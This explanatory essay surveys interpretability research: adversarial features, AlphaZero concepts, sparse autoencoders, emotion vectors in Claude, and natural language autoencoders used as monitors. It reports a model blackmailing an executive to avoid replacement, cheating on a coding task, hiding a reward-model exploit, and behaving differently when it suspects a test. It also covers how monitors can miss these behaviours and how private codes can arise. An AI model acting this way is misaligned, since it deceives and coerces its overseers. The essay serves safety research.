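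Later work narrowed the conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran showed the same year that one can also construct alterations that fool a particular network but teach a new one nothing, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the invisible features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images, so the features may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. People are also somewhat sensitive to these features. In a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people choosing which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat picked the one altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance.

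The original result is still evidence against explaining an image classifier's output by the features a person would point to. A network said to recognise a dog by its ears and muzzle may have relied partly on a texture too faint for people to see. But how much a network relies on such patterns depends on its training. Developers can train networks to resist small changes to an image, which usually makes them somewhat less accurate, and the features these networks still use tend to look more meaningful to people.

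### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, which makes it a good candidate for having chess concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of these concepts and teach them to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

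Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers assumed that it prefers one line of play to another because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Let z⁺ be the activation at step t of the line that AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ the activation at the same step of a worse line. They looked for a list of numbers v such that

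v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at or near zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To find out which could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing a given concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also wanted concepts new to people, so they kept those they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This test is indirect because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero,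 so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to play could also be counted as new.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, without any verbal explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

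| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. All of them improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle. No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and it learned much faster from examples of the concept than from random positions. Without the same check on people, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned a particular concept or learned to expect AlphaZero to avoid the natural move. The later puzzles may also have been easier.

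In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed, so in one continuation White could profitably give up the queen. The grandmaster called the idea clever and explained it in the usual terms, as a way to provoke a weakness that would help a later attack. Players already knew the provoking move, but the plan it made possible was new. When Schut and colleagues compared this concept with ones that people had labelled, they found it was most strongly linked to "space" and "recapture".

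This result supports part of the argument for new words. AlphaZero weighs familiar considerations differently, giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, which leads to plans that strong players had overlooked. But the players could learn at least some of these plans from examples and discuss them in their existing vocabulary. The study is not evidence that people can learn everything in AlphaZero, because the concepts shown to the grandmasters had already passed a test of teachability. Even among these concepts, one grandmaster seems not to have learned the one being taught, finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missing it in another puzzle afterwards. That concept involved giving up material and leaving the king less protected in return for space, which goes against habits that players learn early.

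### Splitting activations into features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation x into a longer list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

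x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction of length one, and each strength is zero or positive. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the strengths so as to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activation (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation from the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, or from the third alone with a strength of 5. Training penalises the total strength, so the autoencoder uses the third direction and represents the activation as one feature rather than two.

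The autoencoder learns its features without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages where it activates most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. To score the label, they give it to a model that has no access to the feature's activations and have that model predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A version that needs less compute asks the model only to pick out the passages where the feature is active.

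Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of scoring in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 of about 300,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8. A neuron with a low score may still be meaningful, since the labelling model may have missed the right description. Cammarata's much higher estimate for the same network suggests that this happened often. Even a high-scoring label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" may fit the passages where a feature is strongest but miss a wider range of weaker responses. Predicting when a feature is active also doesn't show what it does.

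To test whether a feature affects a model's output, researchers change the feature and watch what happens to the output, as they do in tests of causal abstraction. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers set it to a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that one direction in the network corresponds closely to a concept people have a name for.

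A readable label with a good score makes a feature worth testing by intervention, but the label alone is limited evidence about what the network computes. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024. When they replaced the model's real activations with the rebuilt ones, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features had left out important information. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two large autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features. Thomas Heap and colleagues showed that features from a language model with random weights can get label scores similar to those from a trained one, so some of the apparent meaning must come from patterns in the text itself.

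### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and looked for a direction, or vector, matching each one in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

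Almost any list of words would yield vectors this way, so their existence means little, and the researchers tested them on new material. One test used a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and felt great. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector, though no word in the message expressed fear. The vectors' main axis of variation also matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a correlation of 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a simple analysis of the words alone might give a similar pattern.

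The better evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. In one test, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. (The final version recognised the test too often for its results to be useful.) Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of an activation, raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting it, or adding "calm", reduced the rate to zero.

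Steering also affected cheating. One programming task required the model to add up 100,000 numbers faster than the ordinary method allows. Without steering, the model cheated in 30% of runs by checking a few numbers and applying a formula that works only for evenly spaced lists. It cheated in every run when "desperate" was added and in none when it was subtracted. The text of the steered runs showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed the influence.

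In these cases, we can predict what an intervention will do from the human word for the concept, but in others we can do so less reliably. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common, so knowing whether an emotion is pleasant isn't enough to predict its effect. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to go along with a user's delusions.

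The larger difference is that a person's desperation belongs to that person and usually lasts, while the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next stretch of text. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state in the assistant and did not find convincing evidence of one, though they think the model could recover earlier emotions from the conversation when needed. It is therefore misleading to say that the model is desperate, and more accurate to say that a representation of desperation is influencing what it writes.

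Sofroniew and colleagues call this a "functional emotion" and stress that it does not imply subjective experience. They do not address whether the model has such experience, and their interventions could not answer that question because they show only how a representation affects behaviour. The method also has the weakness that Hewitt and colleagues warned about. Because the search starts from 171 English words, it can find machine counterparts of those words, but not an influence on blackmail that has no name.

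### Fazi's argument that no translation exists

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues in *Beyond Human* (2021) that human and deep-learning representations are incommensurable, a term philosophers of science had used for rival theories that share no common measure. If so, the problem is more than a missing vocabulary. Explainable AI tries to "re-present" to the human mind what a network has already represented, which, according to Fazi, assumes that the two kinds of representation have something in common. Fazi rejects this assumption because deep learning forms its abstractions by its own computational procedures, no longer constrained by human ways of representing the world.

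If Fazi's view means that no representation in a network corresponds to a human concept, the evidence is against it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the "desperate" vector match human concepts closely enough for researchers to predict the effects of interventions, which a loose analogy would not allow. Fazi's view is more plausible as a claim about the parts of a network's computation that these concepts don't cover. The faint image patterns and the part of GPT-4's activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild both affect what the network does, and nobody has fully described either in human terms. Successful examples can't rule out that most of a network is like this, because researchers naturally publish the features they can name.

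But a failure to translate something so far is not evidence that it can't be translated. Yampolskiy gives a more formal reason to expect a limit by comparing an explanation to a compressed file. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions might likewise have no explanation shorter than the whole calculation. The counting is correct, but it applies to all possible strings, most of which look random. It does not show whether a trained network's decisions are among the incompressible ones, and a network that handles new cases well has presumably learned some regularity.

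Fazi could reply that the grandmasters never acquired AlphaZero's concept. In the network, that concept is a direction in a 16,384-dimensional space, while the players learned a human idea that leads to some of the same moves. This is true, but people don't meet that standard with one another either. A student who learns an opening from Kramnik does not copy the state of Kramnik's brain, and we judge the student's understanding by the moves they find in new positions.

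## Can a network's internal states be put into plain language?

Asking a language model what it is doing, or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, is the easiest way to get a plain-language account of its behaviour, but neither is reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises the older evidence. When researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, the answer often stayed the same, so it can't have depended on the steps they changed. When they put a misleading hint in the question, models followed the hint without mentioning it.

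In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. They then added a line of code to its opening instructions describing a small reward for even answers. Claude now almost always gave an even number, and it never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt could remove the effect, and it did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. But where it did occur, the added line must have caused it, because nothing else had changed.

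People also give mistaken reasons for their choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then, on some trials, secretly swapped the faces. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had their own record of the choice. A language model's activations are the nearest thing to such a record. Researchers can copy every number in them, but then have to work out what the numbers mean.

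### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The name comes from Adam Karvonen and colleagues. A language model produces an activation at each layer for every word or word fragment it reads. Researchers copy one of these activations into the oracle's input, where a word's embedding would normally go, and add a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

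To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answers, and they can get these by controlling what the target model reads. For example, they tell an assistant to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply, then take an activation from the conversation that follows. When asked how the assistant engages the user, the oracle should answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answer better if they are first trained on a more general task, reproducing the text that led to an activation.

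Researchers can ask an oracle directly about anything that interests them. But they can train it only on questions they can answer themselves, and must then trust it on questions they can't, such as what a model intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to spot than errors in an unprompted description, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would be. Their simple training recipe probably made both faults worse.

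### From activation to text and back

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method called the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs neither questions nor known answers. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces an activation. The sparse autoencoders of the previous section also rebuild activations, but from a fixed list of features that someone has to label afterwards.

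Training minimises the reconstruction error

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

where h is an activation scaled to length one, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from z. The researchers report the result as the share of the variation between activations that survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If using the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

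Two plain copies of the target model could not learn this task, because a verbaliser that had never received an activation in place of a word wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read passages cut off at a random point and listed what a language model would most need to consider to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write this summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically captured 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations.

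In the second stage, the verbaliser wrote its own descriptions instead of imitating summaries. Reinforcement learning, which means learning from a score, made it more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor could closely rebuild the activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned to use the descriptions better. The finished NLAs recovered a share of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the share rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 specialised processors.

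The formula for L does not require readable English. In early experiments without the imitation stage, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while their scores improved. Imitating the summaries taught the verbaliser to begin with ordinary prose, and an extra penalty in the second stage discouraged it from moving far from that style.

In one example, Opus 4.6 was asked to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The NLA's description of that activation called the text playful verse building to a punchline and gave possible endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit". It also quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

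To test whether the model had planned to rhyme on "rabbit", the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two results and added it to the model's real activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines. The result is still good evidence that the model had prepared a rhyme in advance, because the test depends on what the model wrote, not on how convincing the description was.

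### Findings from audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which can be checked without relying on the descriptions that prompted the search.

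In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without pointing out the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this account. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

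Researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without writing so, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would mislead its examiners. They generated descriptions of the model's internal states at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were aware by this measure. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

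Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected when they changed the conditions. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Steering the model toward representations of being tested raised the measure, and steering away from them lowered it, on all six evaluations they tried. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way. A model could register that a question has the format of an exam without believing it is being tested. The measure is therefore reasonable evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

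In the hardest trial, an auditing game, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools but no NLA.

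The NLA's two halves began as copies of the altered model, which had been trained on documents about an invented research paper on these biases, so when a description mentioned "known reward model biases", the phrase could have come from the activation or from what the verbaliser had learned. An auditor may not care, because either way the knowledge came from the model under investigation. But the difference matters for the claim that an NLA describes what is in an activation.

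### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

A description can be enough for the reconstructor if it distinguishes one activation from others, even if it doesn't explain what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and a description that mentions these words but adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The words alone may give the reconstructor everything it can use. If so, deleting the added claim would not affect the score, and replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not either.

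Some changes of wording do move the reconstruction, as "mouse" did. But the score rises when a word brings the rebuilt activation closer to the real one, and a false word in the right general area raises it as much as a true one. The change in the model's output, rather than the score, confirmed the account of the rhyme. Researchers can run such a test on a rhyme, but it is much harder to design one for a hidden aim that nobody has specified, and auditors most want the tool for cases of that kind.

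Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the problem in their own NLAs. They had another model check each claim the descriptions made about the text the target model was reading. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. When the target model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. The clearest sign was that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstruction score rose. The researchers advise readers to look for themes, and to give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, since these are more often true.

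### Checking one claim at a time

Between July and November 2026, several researchers tested these descriptions more closely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered descriptions from an NLA that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, changing one claim at a time, such as a colour, to see whether the reconstruction depended on it. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made the reconstruction clearly worse when changed, although the descriptions as a whole gave good reconstructions. Paraphrasing a description did little damage to the reconstruction score, while hiding its content words ruined it, so the score depended mainly on the general subject.

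The score gives a reader almost no reason to believe any one of the claims, though it doesn't show that 98% of them were false, since a true claim can also make no difference to the score. The 2% is also a minimum, because in a control test the method detected a topic that was definitely in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also trained simple probes on the same activations, and they recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the details were probably missing from the activation, in which case any name or date the verbaliser supplies is a guess based on the theme.

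*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two tasks for a description of an activation, which are identifying that activation among others and helping a reader tell a true description of it from a false one. Training rewards only the first. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each description into an activation, then measured its distance from the real one. The correct description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from it only in a single false claim, the correct description came closer just 60.2% of the time, in a sample of 35. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

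A human reader would have a harder task, because the judge could compare each account with the real activation. But Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as the true account, and such descriptions contain errors, which may have made the pairs harder to separate. The false claims were all about the conversation, so the test did not cover claims about a model's plans, which nobody can check by rereading the conversation.

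The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which a false word serves as a signal between them. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs of small networks trained on invented stories, where the true content of every activation was known. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser made little use of the false words when it read the same text. The larger NLAs show little sign of such codes so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French with only a small loss. When Denamganaï had an uninvolved model reword them, the loss was 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description.

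### Attempts at repair

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to improve an NLA for the small open model Qwen3-8B. The standard NLA reads one layer at one point in the text, so it misses whatever the model represents elsewhere. In the auditing game, for instance, a verbaliser that read a later layer mentioned some of the altered model's habits but never the scoring program behind them. Bazzani and Mossing let the verbaliser read 28 layers at once, along with a weighted combination of the activations at earlier points. In a short final stage, they also had another model reward claims it could verify and penalise claims it could refute. The combined version beat the standard NLA on most of their tests, and the final stage made its claims about the text substantially more accurate.

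Penalising false claims from the beginning of training taught the verbaliser to be vague. One passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The standard NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The version penalised throughout made fewer errors because it was less specific, describing an "academic event or presentation", probably at a university.

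Longer training also had mixed effects. Every test score rose for the first 100 rounds, then some fell while the reconstruction kept improving. One score that stopped rising came from a test of why the model had made a mistake. Qwen answered several multiple-choice questions in which a mark indicated the right option, then one in which it indicated a wrong option. If Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly once the mark was removed, the mark had caused the error. Neither more training nor the new designs made the NLA better at recognising these cases. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If this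 holds more widely, a description of an activation may report what the model has registered without revealing which part of it affected the model's behaviour.

Verbalisers can also fill gaps with general knowledge about the world. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted in March 2002. A verbaliser might report only that an award ceremony took place, or it might add a plausible but wrong date and host. With an oracle, it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from misreading the activation or from the way the model answers questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore use two models. The first produces an approximate reconstruction of the original text from the activation, without being given any question. The second answers questions using only that text,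 which a person can inspect.

They then trained the first model by generating eight attempts at each text and favouring those that preserved its gist, details, names and numbers. Scores were up to 17.1 percentage points higher for gist and up to 9.3 higher for detail than with the best earlier method. They compared their method with activation oracles and several others, but not with NLAs. But in the version with the largest improvement in gist, repeated phrases made up at least half of the text in 37% of reconstructions, compared with 1.5% before this training. One model both supplied the training rewards and judged the results, which may have inflated the scores. In a separate trial on medical summaries, scored by a different judge, the method invented patients' names far less often than the other methods did.

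Dingeto proposes changing the target model itself. During training, small added predictors have to recover chosen facts from the model's activations, so it learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple probe can read. This resembles List's proposal to build systems whose states really work like beliefs and goals. In the networks trained on invented stories, new verbalisers then reported the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, a new verbaliser reported the facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never without the change.

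The greater benefit was a way of checking the verbaliser. An independent probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% in the unmodified model. When Dingeto had an adversary rewrite descriptions to be false but still get high reconstruction scores, the probe's accuracy was 95%, while in the unmodified model it fell to chance. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, and in Pythia these were whether particular words were present. It is much harder to specify in advance what a probe should measure to detect an intention.

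### Comparing two versions of a model

NLAs have done better at describing how further training changes a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the original and the retrained model the same text, subtract one activation from the other and have the verbaliser describe the result:

Δ = h(retrained) − h(original)

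This makes sense only if the verbaliser responds sensibly to sums and differences of activations, which were absent from its training. One test used analogies. If you take the activation for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the description should mention "queen". Across four models and thousands of analogies, the descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word.

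They then examined models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word, with 20 different words for each of the four original models. The prompts were neutral and did not mention any secret. The descriptions of Δ revealed the word for most of these models, often at points before the user's message, so the retrained model did not have to write anything. Here the verbaliser came from the original model and had never learned the secret, so the word must have come from the activations. This answers the doubt about the auditing game for a simple case. One exception was "book", which the verbaliser mentioned for almost every model, so its success with that word is weak evidence that it read the secret from the activations.

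Extra training on such differences improved the results for words that the verbaliser had not practised. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The method can also fail when a model has been heavily retrained. The original NLA was useless for a version of Qwen that its developers had trained extensively on computer code, because the model had changed so much.

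A secret word is an easy target because it is a single concept with a name. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested the NLA on three models that had learned to give reckless advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read the NLA's descriptions and guessed what had changed in each model, and a grader scored its guesses from 1 to 5. The NLA averaged 2.7, compared with 3.2 for activation oracles, 3.6 for the best method and 1.8 for an agent that could only question the models. Most of the NLA's descriptions opened with remarks about genre and format, such as the tone of a blog article, and the agent mistook these for the main finding.

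### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others.

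The change is partly because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems or covering up a forbidden action.

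Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Tests of NLAs support this caution, since a sentence in a description can be false even when the reconstruction is excellent. NLAs also require a lot of computation because they generate hundreds of words for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every point in a transcript of more than about 10,000 words or word fragments. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging neighbouring activations before describing them. This worked well for a model that was making up a record, because the signs of fabrication lasted for the whole passage, but it blurred anything that appeared only briefly.

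A monitor of this kind is most useful for raising suspicions that someone then checks by other means. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. In one of Anthropic's tests, which gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions contained no sign of this suspicion, even right beside those words.
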